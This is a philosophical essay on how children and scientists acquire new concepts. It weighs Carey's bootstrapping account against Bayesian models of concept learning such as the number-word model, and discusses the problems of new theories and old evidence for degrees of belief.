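This seems right. A student may learn to speak French from a course taught entirely in English, but the course is not a translation of any French sentence. Similarly, a procedure can produce a new system from an old one without matching each new statement to an old one with the same meaning. Rips and Hespos would need to show that the child could define the new concepts at some point in the process. The obvious definition of density is weight divided by volume, but the child can't yet understand "weight" in the sense the definition requires.

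Carey's case is weaker for numbers, because people can define them. Mathematicians have defined the counting numbers from the number one and the idea of a next number. They have also defined them from logic and the principle that two sets are equal in number if their members match one to one. Carey says that if infants turned out to have the resources for such a definition, she would no longer claim that learning to count increases expressive power, and would claim only to describe how children come to use those resources.

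Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, suspects that children may form concepts of exact large numbers by combining their exact tracking of a few objects with their rough sense of larger quantities, without needing the list of number words. Carey answers that people without such a list should then have these concepts too. Researchers have found no sign of them among the Pirahã, an Amazonian people with no counting words, or among deaf people who grew up in numerate societies without learning a counting system. Clarke argues in *Number Nativism* (2025) that the usual evidence does not refute the idea that humans represent exact numbers from birth, but accepts that its supporters still need positive evidence.

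Carey has begun to study what logic infants have, but says she does not yet know. The answer also matters for Bayesian accounts of learning to count, because they assume that children can already combine concepts in complicated logical ways. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) describes one such account, a computer model.

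## Probabilistic models of concept learning

Carey allows that conditionalization may describe how a child tests a guess about a new concept, but not how she becomes able to make the guess. Psychologists who build probabilistic models of learning hope to explain more than the testing. Gopnik (2011), in *A unified account of abstract structure and conceptual change*, argues that children need no separate process such as bootstrapping. In her view, even very young children implicitly consider many structured hypotheses, such as networks of causes, and update the probability of each as evidence comes in. She thinks the same process can take them from one general theory to another, and points out that giving children a goldfish to look after can change how they understand living things.

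A 2007 experiment by Laura Schulz, Elizabeth Bonawitz and Thomas Griffiths suggests how evidence might affect a general assumption (Eberhardt and Danks describe it in detail in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*). Children normally prefer physical explanations of physical symptoms to psychological ones. The experimenters read them a story in which an animal had a physical symptom on each of seven days. The animal felt scared every day, while the possible physical causes changed from day to day. Children who had heard the story were more willing to attribute the symptom to fear. In the Bayesian model, physical causes start with a much higher probability, but only fear can by itself explain the symptom on all seven days.

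Learners can also acquire general assumptions from evidence, and the psychologist Fei Xu has studied how infants do this. Someone who opens several bags and finds that each holds balls of a single color may conclude that bags usually do. If she then draws a red ball from a new bag, she can infer that the rest are probably red. Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum also modeled how children might work out whether a new word, "blicket", means Dalmatian, dog or animal. If an adult uses the word only for three Dalmatians, the meaning "Dalmatian" becomes more probable, because the choice of examples would otherwise be a coincidence.

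All these learners already have the concepts their hypotheses require, such as fear, color and dog. To explain new concepts, modellers need hypotheses that learners can build from simpler parts.

### Building rules from parts

Many probabilistic models of concept learning follow Fodor in assuming a "language of thought", a stock of mental symbols that people combine much as they combine words. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) mentions classic experiments in which people see objects of various shapes, colors and sizes and have to work out what a "dax" is, which might be anything small or red.

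A model of this task starts with primitives (symbols it does not build from others) and rules for combining them. In this case the primitives are "small", "red" and "round", and the rules combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Each combination is a hypothesis about what "dax" means.

The model then needs a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any evidence. Most such priors favor short expressions. Suppose each added symbol makes a rule ten times less probable. "Red" has one symbol and "small or red" has three, so "red" starts out 100 times more probable.

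A likelihood is the probability of an observation if a given rule is true. Suppose a teacher labels objects correctly nine times out of ten. If she calls a small blue object a dax, that label has a probability of 0.9 under the rule "small or red" and 0.1 under the rule "red". The table shows how the longer rule becomes more probable than the shorter one, ignoring all other rules and any objects on which these two agree.

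| Small objects of other colors called "dax" | Odds, "red" to "small or red" | Credence in "small or red" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 11 to 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 45% |
| 3 | 1 to 7 | 88% |
| 4 | 1 to 66 | 98% |

Each example changes the odds by a factor of nine. But a learner who always acts on the more probable rule would switch rules only at the third example. A sudden change in what a child says could therefore result from conditionalization alone.

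Longer rules allow far too many combinations to list, so the model also needs a search procedure. A common one starts with a rule, changes part of it at random, and keeps the new version with a chance that depends on how probable it is compared with the old one. In the long run, the procedure spends time on each rule in proportion to that rule's probability given the evidence.

### A model that learns to count

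*Bootstrapping in a language of thought* applies this method to number words. Each hypothesis is a short program that takes a set of things and returns a number word, or no answer. The primitives include tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members, operations such as removing a member, and logical words. A program can also find the next or previous word in the counting list and apply itself to another set (recursion).

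The model starts without a rule for counting, but it can build one from these parts. In English, the rule is roughly to say "one" if the set has one member, and otherwise to remove a member, find the word for what is left, and say the next word in the list. Given three ducks, the program removes one duck and then another. It labels the last duck "one" and moves one word along the list for each duck it removed, which gives "three".

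Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman tested the model on simulated examples, each pairing a number word with a set. They took the frequency of each word from transcripts of conversations with children aged 20 to 40 months, in which "one" is by far the most common. In their main setting, the speaker uses the right word 75 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of ten words at random. A program therefore assigns the right word a probability of 0.775 if it gives that word, 0.1 if it gives no answer, and 0.025 if it gives a wrong answer. A program that leaves "five" undefined thus fits the data better than one that gets it wrong, which may be why children who know only "one" and "two" don't give the later words definite meanings.

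At first, the most probable program handled only the word "one". As the examples accumulated, programs that also handled "two" and then "three" became the most probable, followed by one that used the counting rule. The table shows four programs after 200 examples.

| What the program says | Probability after 200 examples |
|---|---|
| The correct word for every set, by counting | 0.39 |
| "One", "two" and "three", with no answer for larger sets | About 7 in a million |
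| "One" and "two", with no answer for larger sets | About 2 in a billion |
| "One" for a single thing and "two" for everything else | Less than 1 in a trillion trillion |

(Other programs that also count correctly share much of the remaining probability.)

When the examples instead followed a singular and plural system, with one word for single things and another for any larger set, the model learned that system quickly. It also learned a system that starts again at "one" after five, but only after the researchers adjusted the search to try suitable recursive rules more often. They conclude that ordinary counting is no more built in than these alternatives.

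This only partly answers Rips and colleagues' example of the twins Fran and Jan. The model shows why a learner would not expect number words to start again without evidence that they do. But the counting list is one of the model's primitives, and Jan's problem is that her list goes back to the beginning after "nine". The researchers acknowledge that their model does not explain how children learn that the next word is always a new one, though they think a similar method could.

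The model also doesn't predict when children will learn to count. It gives recursive programs an extra penalty, which in the main setting makes them about 72 billion times less probable at the start. Without this penalty, the model learns the counting rule too early, roughly after "one". The stages appear in the right order over a very wide range of penalties, but their timing depends on the penalty chosen.

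The researchers read the probability of each stage as the proportion of children who should be at that stage. Eberhardt and Danks object to such comparisons in other Bayesian models. Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 given the evidence. Ideal reasoners with the same evidence and the same prior should all choose the third, but researchers often count it as a success when 30, 30 and 40 per cent of people choose the first, second and third. Children hear different amounts of counting, so they should differ somewhat. They might also search at random, with each child settling on one hypothesis for a while. But random search is an extra assumption that does not follow from conditionalization.

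### Evidence or analogy?

In Carey's account, a child learns to count by noticing an analogy between the list of number words and small sets. In the model, she learns because she hears larger number words that her present rule can't explain. If she heard only "one", "two" and "three", she would have no reason to change that rule. One could test the two accounts against each other by giving children who know three number words extra practice with those three.

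Das, Cheyette and colleagues report in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend* that extra counting practice with small numbers sped up the change in a 2020 experiment, which favors the analogy. Davidson, Eng and Barner found that many children who can count out a set don't yet know that neighboring number words differ by one, which also fits poorly with the earlier model.

Das and colleagues built a model in 2026 that includes the analogy. A child who knows three number words can match two steps along the list ("one" to "two" and "two" to "three") with two additions of one object. A child who knows only two words has one such match, which could easily be chance. Once the model has found the pattern, it can store one rule instead of several separate meanings. It then extends the rule to words for sets too large to picture, and treats the number words as symbols for quantities in their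 own right. It also reproduces later stages, in which children learn to compare numbers and to add one without counting from the beginning.

The same model covers fractions. Before children connect fractions with continuous quantities such as length, they often treat them as odd pairs of counting numbers, and may add 1/2 and 1/3 to get 2/5. Das and colleagues say that earlier models build in every primitive the final system needs, while theirs invents a new type of symbol. This is true of how the model moves between stages, but it is less clear that the model avoids the old objection of building in what is supposed to be learned, because the researchers gave it 75 possible systems for the counting numbers, including the stages they wanted to explain, and 110 for fractions.

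### Storing concepts for later use

If a model keeps the same hypotheses, prior and likelihood throughout, the order of the evidence does not affect the final credences, because multiplying the same numbers in another order gives the same result. Order does seem to affect people. Zhao, Bramley and Lucas (2022), in *Powering up causal generalization*, found that participants identified a complex causal rule only when they saw the examples in a helpful order.

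To explain this, they built a model whose hypotheses about causes are small programs, which it makes by applying simple functions to one another. The model can save a piece of a successful program and reuse it as a single part of a longer one.

In the dax example, "(small or red) and round" has five symbols, so with a factor of a tenth for each symbol, its prior is proportional to 1 in 100,000. A learner who has already stored "small or red" under the name "dax" can write the rule as "dax and round", which has three symbols and a prior proportional to 1 in 1,000. She will therefore need less evidence to reach the longer rule than someone who starts with the complicated examples.

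Zhao, Lucas and Bramley report four experiments in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024). People who saw the same evidence in different orders formed systematically different concepts, and sometimes early examples led them down a "garden path" to a simple idea that got in the way of a better one. Their model matched these results more closely than rival models did. This is good evidence that what people learn depends on what they have already formulated. It is weaker evidence about children's concepts of weight or life, because building a longer rule such as "dax and round" does not make its component "dax" obsolete.

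Stored concepts can also let a learner form new hypotheses. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine only five symbols at a time, so it can't formulate a six-symbol rule, however much evidence favors it. But if it first learns and names two three-symbol rules, it can combine the names to express all six symbols. Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, argue more generally that people get new ideas by making small random changes to their present model of the world and recombining its parts. On this account, a child may be unable to form a concept yet because none of her current ideas is close enough to it.

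### Was everything built in?

Critics say that nothing in such a model is really new, because the modeller has specified every hypothesis in advance. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, replies by distinguishing what she calls latent hypotheses, which a system could in principle represent, from explicit ones, which it has actually formulated.

She uses the analogy of an English typewriter with an endless supply of paper. It could produce *The Tempest*, but not a poem in Russian or a painting by Vermeer. *The Tempest* is in this sense latent in the typewriter from the start, but nobody can read, edit or burn it until someone has typed it. Likewise, a child can compare and test a hypothesis only after formulating it.

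Perfors argues that every learner, human or artificial, must have a latent space. Any explanation of how a learner added a new hypothesis to that space would describe a process, and everything that process could produce would form a larger latent space, just as fixed as the first. Only hypotheses that appeared for no reason would fall outside such a space, and their appearance would not count as learning. Like Carey in her reply to Rey, she concludes that every concept is innate, but only in a trivial sense.

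Rule and Piantadosi go further, arguing from the fact that some very simple systems of rules can carry out any possible computation, given enough memory and time. If the mind is such a system and concepts are computations, then it can in principle express any concept, and learning can only bring concepts within practical reach. Both conditions are open to dispute. Even if both hold, Rule and Piantadosi do not explain how a computation that sorts steel from aluminum comes to be about density, because they deliberately take no position on what gives a concept its content.

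Perfors answers the charge as it applies to Fodor's puzzle. Any theory of learning has to start with some abilities, so a probabilistic model is not at fault for listing them. One can still object to a particular list. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, acknowledge that modellers typically assume the primitives in advance. If a model started with "weight" and "density" as primitives, its learning to use them correctly would tell us little about how children separate the two.

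The distinction also limits what Bayes' rule explains. In the number model, the counting rule has a tiny probability before the first example. That probability is part of the researcher's description of an ideal learner; a two-year-old who has never formulated the rule has no credence in it. When she does formulate it, she moves it from the latent space to the explicit one through search. Perfors agrees that the learner does this by manipulating the parts from which she builds hypotheses, not by comparing the hypotheses. Bayes' rule can help guide the search, but most models use a search procedure that researchers chose because it finds good answers, not because children are known to search that way. Gopnik says that more realistic accounts of search still need to be developed.

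### Carey's reply

Carey answered Gopnik and Xu in 2011. She agrees with Xu that people usually learn the assumptions that guide their guesses. But to conclude that all the objects in a bag have the same color, an infant must already be able to represent bags, objects and colors. To decide whether "blicket" means Dalmatian, dog or animal, a child must already have all three concepts. Psychologists have to explain both how people come to believe something and how they come to have the concepts that the belief requires. Carey says that Xu's models explain the first, while her own book is about the second.

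Carey makes the same reply to Gopnik's examples. Statistical evidence can help a child infer what someone wants, but that does not explain how the child can represent desires at all. Gopnik and Xu also suggested that children might learn the concepts Carey regards as innate, such as object and agent. Carey calls this little more than a guess, since nobody had yet built a model that learned these concepts from simpler ones.

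The reply is convincing about "blicket" and the bags, but less so about the number model, which appeared the following year. None of the model's primitives means "seven", yet it ends with a program that labels sets of seven correctly. Carey could object that the model already had every ability it needed to form that program, but the child in her own account also starts with a word list, small sets and the ability to compare them. She and the modellers therefore differ here mainly over what leads the child to combine them.

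Some Bayesian models can posit a hidden variable, which is something unobserved that would explain a pattern in the observations. For example, if two lamps in different rooms always flicker together, a learner might suppose that they share a faulty supply, without knowing anything else about it. Carey concedes that this process may create new concepts, and that bootstrapping is therefore not the only way to get them. She says it would be very interesting if someone showed that concepts such as belief, living thing, heat or integer could emerge this way, but she still thinks bootstrapping is the more likely source.

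A hidden variable begins much like Kepler's *vis motrix*, as a symbol for whatever produces a certain effect. The learner can find out more about it later. The remaining difficulty is to show that the variable represents heat and isn't just a number that improves her predictions.

### What a model of weight or heat would have to do

The number models don't settle the case of weight, because a child who learns to count keeps her old concepts. A modeller of weight might begin with hidden variables. Suppose a child handles blocks of five materials in four sizes. She could remember the weight of each of the 20 blocks, or she could store one number for each material and one for each size, nine in all, and multiply the two for a given block to get its weight. A preference for short descriptions would favor the second method, and the numbers for the materials would be their densities. With only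 two materials in two sizes, she would need four numbers either way, so experience with a few blocks might not be enough to favor the second method.

This would be a promising start, but the modeller could easily build in the answer by accident. If the data are weights in grams, the model has been given the adult concept of weight. The children in the experiments by Smith and colleagues often thought that a grain of rice weighs nothing, so the data should be closer to how heavy things feel. And if the model can already multiply a size by a number for each material, then density is a short expression that it only has to test. The model might explain why children adopt the concept of density at eight rather than four, but not how they became able to formulate it.

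The model should also reproduce the children's mistakes. Before the change, a single simulated child should allow for size when sorting some covered blocks, yet say that a large aluminum cylinder is made of a heavier kind of stuff than a small brass one. A model in which each child has one of two adult concepts would fail this test, even if the group as a whole gave the right mixture of answers. The new idea of material, according to which every piece of a thing weighs something, should appear as part of the same change.

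For heat, the model would have to start with the Florentine Experimenters' single "degree of heat" and, as McCarthy wanted, without the later distinction between heat and temperature. It would then have to split "degree of heat" into those two quantities and merge heat and cold into one.

A modeller who managed this would presumably have written both the old and the new system in one programming language. That would not by itself make the two systems commensurable, because the language would be the modeller's, much as the English used to explain Aristotle is the historian's. Whether the child also has the language would depend on what she can do before the change. One test uses a balance on which a small piece of steel weighs the same as a large piece of aluminum. From this result, a good model of a younger child should yield the conclusion that the two metals are equally heavy kinds of stuff.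 After more experience, and with the same primitives, it should yield the conclusion that steel is denser.

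## The argument that degrees of belief leave out conceptual change

Bayes' rule can tell a learner how strongly the evidence favors one idea of heaviness over another, but only after she has formulated both. This limit doesn't depend on how children think. One can state it as an argument about belief in general:

1. People have credences only in propositions they can entertain.
2. Conditionalization changes a person's credences in a fixed set of propositions, and adds no propositions to the set.
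3. Some rational changes of mind bring in propositions that the person could not entertain before.
4. So conditionalization alone does not describe those changes.

The conclusion is fairly modest. It allows that the gardener who kept worms in a jar had credences and changed them sensibly, and that Priestley could do the same with Lavoisier's claims once he understood them. To conclude that credences are useless, or that nobody really has them, we would need a further premise, such as that a good theory of belief must cover every rational change of mind with a single rule. There is little reason to accept that, since a rule for revising credences can be a good one even if it doesn't tell us which concepts to use.

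The argument also works without incommensurability. A child who learns to count gains new thoughts without losing any. So someone who shares Khalidi's doubts about incommensurability in children can still accept the argument. Incommensurability adds a problem, because some old credences may then have no obvious successors among the new ones.

### Testing the premises

The premise about conditionalization is the safest, since the rule can only revise credences that a person already has.

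The premise that people have credences only in propositions they can entertain has an apparent counterexample. Suppose a teacher tells a class that argon has a full valence shell. A pupil who doesn't know what a valence shell is may still be 95 per cent sure that the sentence is true, because teachers are usually right. But her credence is in the claim that the teacher's sentence is true, whatever it means, and she can entertain that claim. She couldn't use it to predict how argon will behave. If she later learns what the words mean, she may carry the 95 per cent over to the proposition they express. This helps explain how pupils get credences in propositions they couldn't entertain before, since they hear the sentences from people who understand them, but it doesn't explain how Lavoisier got his, because he had to work out his theory for himself.

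A Bayesian could also object to the word "rational" in premise 3. Thinking of a new hypothesis may be luck, and a theory of rationality could reasonably cover only what people do with ideas once they have them. Luck does play a part, but some new concepts are better responses to the evidence than others. The experiments with water and mercury gave chemists a good reason to separate heat from temperature, but no reason to separate weekday heat from Sunday heat. If there can be reasons for and against drawing a new distinction, then drawing it is at least partly a rational matter.

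### A reasoner who already has every proposition

Bayesians can avoid premise 3 by describing an ideal reasoner who can entertain every proposition from the start. She would have had a small credence in the oxygen theory before anyone had done any chemistry, and the experiments would have raised it.

Bayesian theory already idealises people a good deal. On its usual interpretation, as de Canson explains, a rational person is certain of every logical truth, however complicated, which nobody can manage. A defender may ask why one more idealisation should matter. One answer is that a person can often find her logical mistakes by thinking harder about propositions she already understands, so the ideal gives her something to aim at. Telling Priestley in 1770 that he ought to have a credence in the oxygen theory would not have helped him, because he did not yet have the concepts to understand it.

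Kuhn would also doubt that one list of possibilities could serve everyone. He held that people who share a lexicon have access to a set of possible worlds, and that the sets for different lexicons overlap a great deal but never completely. A defender can reply that the ideal list combines the worlds from every lexicon, including lexicons not yet invented. Perhaps such a list makes sense in principle, but nobody could write it out or attach credences to it.

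Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that spreads credence over every model a computer could run, is the nearest thing to an actual proposal. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Richard Ngo (2024) objects that no realistic reasoner could do anything like this, and that it is therefore better not to regard the scheme as idealised thinking.

Now that we understand both theories, we can still use the ideal reasoner to ask how far Priestley's own evidence supported each of them. But the ideal reasoner never acquires a concept, so a description of how she updates can't explain how Priestley or anyone else might acquire one.

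### Combining two classifications

Another reply accepts that two communities may start with different kinds, and builds a finer classification out of both. The method is to put two things in the same group only if each system puts them in the same kind. Here is the result for six bodies:

| Group | Ptolemaic kind | Copernican kind |
|---|---|---|
| Mars, Jupiter | Planet | Planet |
| Sun | Planet | Star |
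| Moon | Planet | Satellite |
| Earth | Body at the center | Planet |
| Sirius | Star | Star |

Mathematicians call this the common refinement of the two classifications. Every kind in either system is a combination of whole groups. Among these bodies, the Ptolemaic planets are Mars, Jupiter, the sun and the moon, and the Copernican planets are Mars, Jupiter and the earth. The groups don't overlap, so they obey Kuhn's no-overlap principle, and anyone with the table can say which of the bodies each side calls planets.

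McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name*, gives another reason to think that mixing classifications can be harmless. Scientists constantly use kinds that cut across one another. In the periodic table, nitrogen and bismuth share a column, but only bismuth is a metal. In biology, some carnivores are mammals and others are not. McDonough therefore gives up the no-overlap principle for kinds within one science and keeps it only as a test of whether two rival systems are incompatible.

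But if kinds can overlap within chemistry without causing problems, overlap alone can't make the Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds incompatible. A chemist can correctly expect bismuth to look like a metal and to form some of the same sorts of compound as arsenic, which is in the same column of the periodic table. The two kinds of planet seem to be incompatible because they lead to conflicting expectations about Mars.

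McDonough compares rival sciences to two card games, Panguingue and Canasta. A Panguingue player who switches to Canasta may keep the six and seven of clubs, hoping to complete a run. Runs don't count in Canasta, so this is a mistake that a complete beginner might not make. One could draw up an accurate table showing which three-card sets count in each game, but the player couldn't use it to decide which cards to keep unless she knew which game she was playing.

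The groups in the astronomers' table also don't determine what anyone should infer about one body from another. Norton, in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, describes how Carnap ran into this problem. Carnap considered a set of objects that might or might not have a certain property, and at first gave every combination the same probability. Learning that two objects have the property then doesn't change the probability that a third has it. Carnap wanted past cases to count, so he gave more probability to combinations in which the objects resemble one another. Norton points out that the expectation that the third object will resemble the first two came from this added assumption and not from the rules of probability.

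Suppose two astronomers accept the same table of groups, and each is 50 per cent sure that the sun has dark spots and 50 per cent sure that Mars does. One expects the sun and Mars to be alike, since both are Ptolemaic planets. The other follows Copernicus and sees no connection between the two. Their credences might be as follows, using invented numbers.

| Possibility | Copernican | Ptolemaic |
|---|---|---|
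| Both have spots | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Only the sun has spots | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Only Mars has spots | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Neither has spots | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Credence that Mars has spots, after learning that the sun does | 0.50 | 0.80 |

We can therefore keep the expectations that go with each kind in the finer classification, as long as we add them as credences. A third astronomer who understands both systems, and thinks each equally likely to be the right guide, would have a credence of 0.65 that Mars has spots. This is a good answer to Kuhn's view that people who know two lexicons must keep them strictly apart. Even if only one set of terms can support predictions, as he thought, a person who doesn't know which set that is can divide her credence between them.

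The table does not answer premise 3. Nobody could have drawn it up before Copernicus, because its last column uses his kinds. It shows how someone who already has both systems can compare them, but not how someone who has only one acquires the other.

Some concepts also don't fit into a table of this sort. McDonough notes that "phlogiston" and "aether" probably both refer to nothing, yet they were different scientific kinds with different roles in research. A table that sorts objects would show no difference between them. The table also needs a definite entry for each object, and the Florentine Experimenters' concept of "degree of heat" may not settle whether a hot cupful or a cool potful of water has more of it.

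### Ngo, Wentworth and degrees of truth

Ngo thinks the trouble with Bayesian epistemology starts with the assumption that people should reason in terms of propositions that are either true or false. He mentions several views that relax other parts of the theory. Radical probabilism, for example, lets people move to any coherent set of credences at any time, even one completely different from the set they had before, but they still need a set of propositions to assign credences to.

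Ngo proposes that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for plainly false to 1 for plainly true. If a shop is roughly 500 metres away, the statement that it is 500 metres away is true as an approximation but false if taken precisely. Ngo also proposes that people should reason with whole models, which are structures that describe some part of the world, such as a set of equations for the weather. Many of our models, including our sense of a friend's personality or of how liquids flow, are hard to put into sentences.

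Ngo's main example is the shape of the earth. "The earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and it is exactly true that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its center. But the conclusion that follows, that every point on the earth's surface is equally far from its center, sounds absurd because the earth has mountains. Ngo therefore separates what is true within a model from how well the model as a whole fits the world. In the spherical model, all the distances are equal. The model is closer to the truth than a flat one, and it is useful for astronomy but not for deciding where to ski. He thinks the same about theories in physics. General relativity is not completely true, because it conflicts with quantum mechanics, but it is closer to the truth than Newton's theory, which is closer than Aristotle's.

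Ngo also argues that Bayesians misdescribe scientific discovery. They measure evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half of the possibilities, so 30 bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis from about a billion. Ngo says that if everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed even one bit about how to unite general relativity with quantum mechanics, they would have finished long ago. He concludes that most of the work lies in constructing theories, which Bayesianism barely addresses. He is probably right about most of the work, but physicists also lack experiments that would distinguish between the existing candidates, and a Bayesian can easily explain that part of the delay.

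He keeps Bayesianism as a special case, for situations simple enough that people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses, just one of them is exactly true, and they only need to find out which. He also admits that he can't define degrees of truth.

In the comments on Ngo's essay, the researcher John Wentworth agreed that Ngo had found real problems but called fuzzy truth values "a step in the wrong direction". When someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, the useful question is how large an error the speaker allows, which is a distance and not a degree of truth. Similarly, a word such as "large" has several meanings, and a single number between 0 and 1 obscures the interesting problem of how listeners work out which one the speaker intends.

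Wentworth's point about approximation also applies to the earth's shape. Every point on the earth's surface is between 6,350 and 6,390 kilometres from its centre. That statement is simply true, because the range allows for mountains, and a navigator can draw conclusions from it in the ordinary way. It is less clear how to set similar bounds on the errors in Aristotle's physics, which aren't all errors about distance, so Ngo's comparisons between whole theories are harder to replace.

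Wentworth proposed keeping ordinary propositions but interpreting them inside a large probabilistic model of the world. One of the model's hidden, or latent, variables could represent what a speaker means. He sees categories with blurred edges as clusters of similar things, and Bayesian statistics already has methods for clusters.

Ngo answered with the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years. The friend has never considered whether it would count as extinction if people had engineered themselves into another species, or had all been frozen for later revival, so Ngo thinks there is no fact about whether the claim covered these cases. Wentworth replied that a Bayesian can be uncertain about what the sentence means, and that some of this uncertainty may remain even if she knows every physical fact about the friend. Ngo asked what could resolve the remaining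 uncertainty, and Wentworth said that nothing could.

This is a consistent way to model the listener, but it seems odd to say the listener is uncertain about what the friend meant if no fact about the friend could settle the question. In any case, the person who asks about freezing and genetic engineering has already thought of them. Neither fuzzy truth values nor latent variables explain how anyone first comes to think of such possibilities.

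Ngo and Wentworth both think that people should reason with large models rather than isolated propositions, and that what a sentence means depends on its context. Wentworth also accepts that Bayesianism by itself provides little or no guidance on how to solve the problems Ngo raises, though he insists that it doesn't make them harder to solve. His position is compatible with the conclusion of the numbered argument. The argument also applies to Ngo's alternative, since a person who hasn't yet constructed a model can neither give it a credence nor judge how close it is to the truth.

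### When one person's concepts determine another's

Wentworth later worked on a related question with David Lorell in *Natural Latents* (2025). They imagine two Bayesian reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

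One of their examples is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Suppose Alice's variable is the temperature, and the two parts of the world are two well-separated regions of the gas. Her variable meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Once she knows the temperature, studying one region tells her nothing more about the other.
- She can work out the temperature from either region alone.

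Wentworth and Lorell prove that when both conditions hold, Bob's variable must determine Alice's, provided that his also accounts for everything the two regions have in common. They call a variable like Alice's a natural latent. Roughly, both regions reveal the temperature, so whatever Bob uses to explain the connection between them must contain that information too. They also prove that Alice has no such guarantee if one of the regions is not enough on its own to determine her variable, since Bob might use the complete state of that region as his.

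This result suggests how some concepts could survive a change of theory, and it fits Norsen's view that physicists kept the concept of temperature while their theories of heat changed. It doesn't cover the hardest cases, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two reasoners make the same predictions about the two parts of the world and divide them up in the same way. Someone who expected equal amounts of heat to warm water and mercury equally would make different predictions from Black. Natural latents also don't always exist.

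Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't show that Bob has Alice's concept. He might know the position and speed of every molecule in one region without ever having thought of calculating the temperature from them. His variable determines hers, but he has no credence in the claim that the gas is at 20 °C until he forms the concept of temperature.

### Lacking a concept and being unsure

Lacking a concept is different from having low confidence in claims that use it. Anyone with a low credence in a claim has a high credence that it is false. As Norton puts it, degrees of probability "span belief and disbelief, not belief and ignorance". Before Priestley had heard of oxygen, he had no credence, high or low, that burning bodies combine with it.

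Vagueness is also different from lacking a concept. A chemist may see a flame clearly and still hesitate to call it bright because it is a borderline case. More facts about the flame might not help her decide. She still has the concept of brightness, since she can easily tell that a bonfire is bright and a dying match is not. Most everyday concepts have borderline cases, so if vagueness meant lacking a concept, people would have very few concepts. Priestley's difficulty with oxygen did not come from hesitating over borderline samples.

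Some philosophers allow imprecise credences, which are ranges rather than single numbers. Someone with little evidence about a claim might have a credence of 0.2 to 0.6 in it. The table compares imprecise credences with other states of mind.

| State of mind | Credence that burning bodies combine with oxygen | Credence that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Imprecise credence | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
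| The widest possible range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| No concept of oxygen | None | None |

The widest range comes closest to having no credence, because it commits a person to no opinion about how likely the claim is. But she still understands the claim. She knows that it can't be more probable than the broader claim that burning bodies combine with something in the air, and she can see why it would matter if a metal gained weight when it burned. Someone without the concept of oxygen might accept the broader claim and weigh the metal just as carefully, but couldn't connect that claim or the metal's weight with a claim about oxygen.

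## Degrees of belief when new possibilities appear

Conditionalization cannot raise or lower the probability of a theory that nobody has formulated, because such a theory has no explicit prior. Philosophers of science call this the problem of new theories. Several philosophers and economists have therefore proposed further rules for awareness growth, the addition of possibilities or distinctions that a person had not considered.

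A related difficulty, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980, is the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit swings round the sun slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right figure, and physicists generally count this as strong support for the theory. But they were already certain of the fact about Mercury. If E is certain, its probability is 1, and so is its probability given any hypothesis H that has a credence above zero. Bayes' rule then gives

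P(H given E) = 1 × P(H) ÷ 1 = P(H)

so the fact about Mercury seems unable to support relativity at all.

Some Bayesians reply that physicists did learn something new in 1915, namely that relativity explains the fact about Mercury. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn are sympathetic, but they point out that this reply works only if physicists already have credences in claims about relativity, so the problem of new theories has to be solved first.

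### Making room for unknown theories

Wenmackers and Romeijn call their proposal open-minded Bayesianism. It relies on a catch-all hypothesis, which Abner Shimony suggested in 1970. The catch-all is the hypothesis that none of the theories formulated so far is true. When someone thinks of a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all.

In their example, a food inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes precautions against salmonella. If it does, each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20 per cent. She orders five dishes, and her test strips are positive for all five. This would be very unlikely even if the restaurant took no precautions, so she begins to wonder whether the strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive.

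The table gives her credences once the five tests are done, before and after she thinks of the strips. It assumes that one of the hypotheses she has formulated is true, and that she would have given them equal credences at the start.

| Hypothesis | Chance of five positives | Credence before she thinks of the strips | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000003 | 0.0000000001 |
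| Careless kitchen | 0.00032 | 0.9999997 | 0.0003 |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | None | 0.9997 |

To get the last column, she gives the contaminated strips the credence she would have given them before the tests, a third, and then applies Bayes' rule to the five results she already has. The old evidence now strongly supports the new hypothesis, and her credence in the careless kitchen falls from near certainty to almost zero. But the careless kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one. Wenmackers and Romeijn add to conditionalization the requirement that a new hypothesis should leave the ratios among the probabilities of the old ones unchanged.

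Wenmackers and Romeijn don't assign a numerical probability to the catch-all, the hypothesis that "something else" is true. Nobody can say how likely five positive tests would be if it were true, so nobody can work out how the tests affect its probability. The inspector's credences therefore hold only on the supposition that she has already thought of the right hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation. They suggest leaving the catch-all out of the calculations most of the time, as in what Kuhn called normal science, and bringing it back when a new theory appears.

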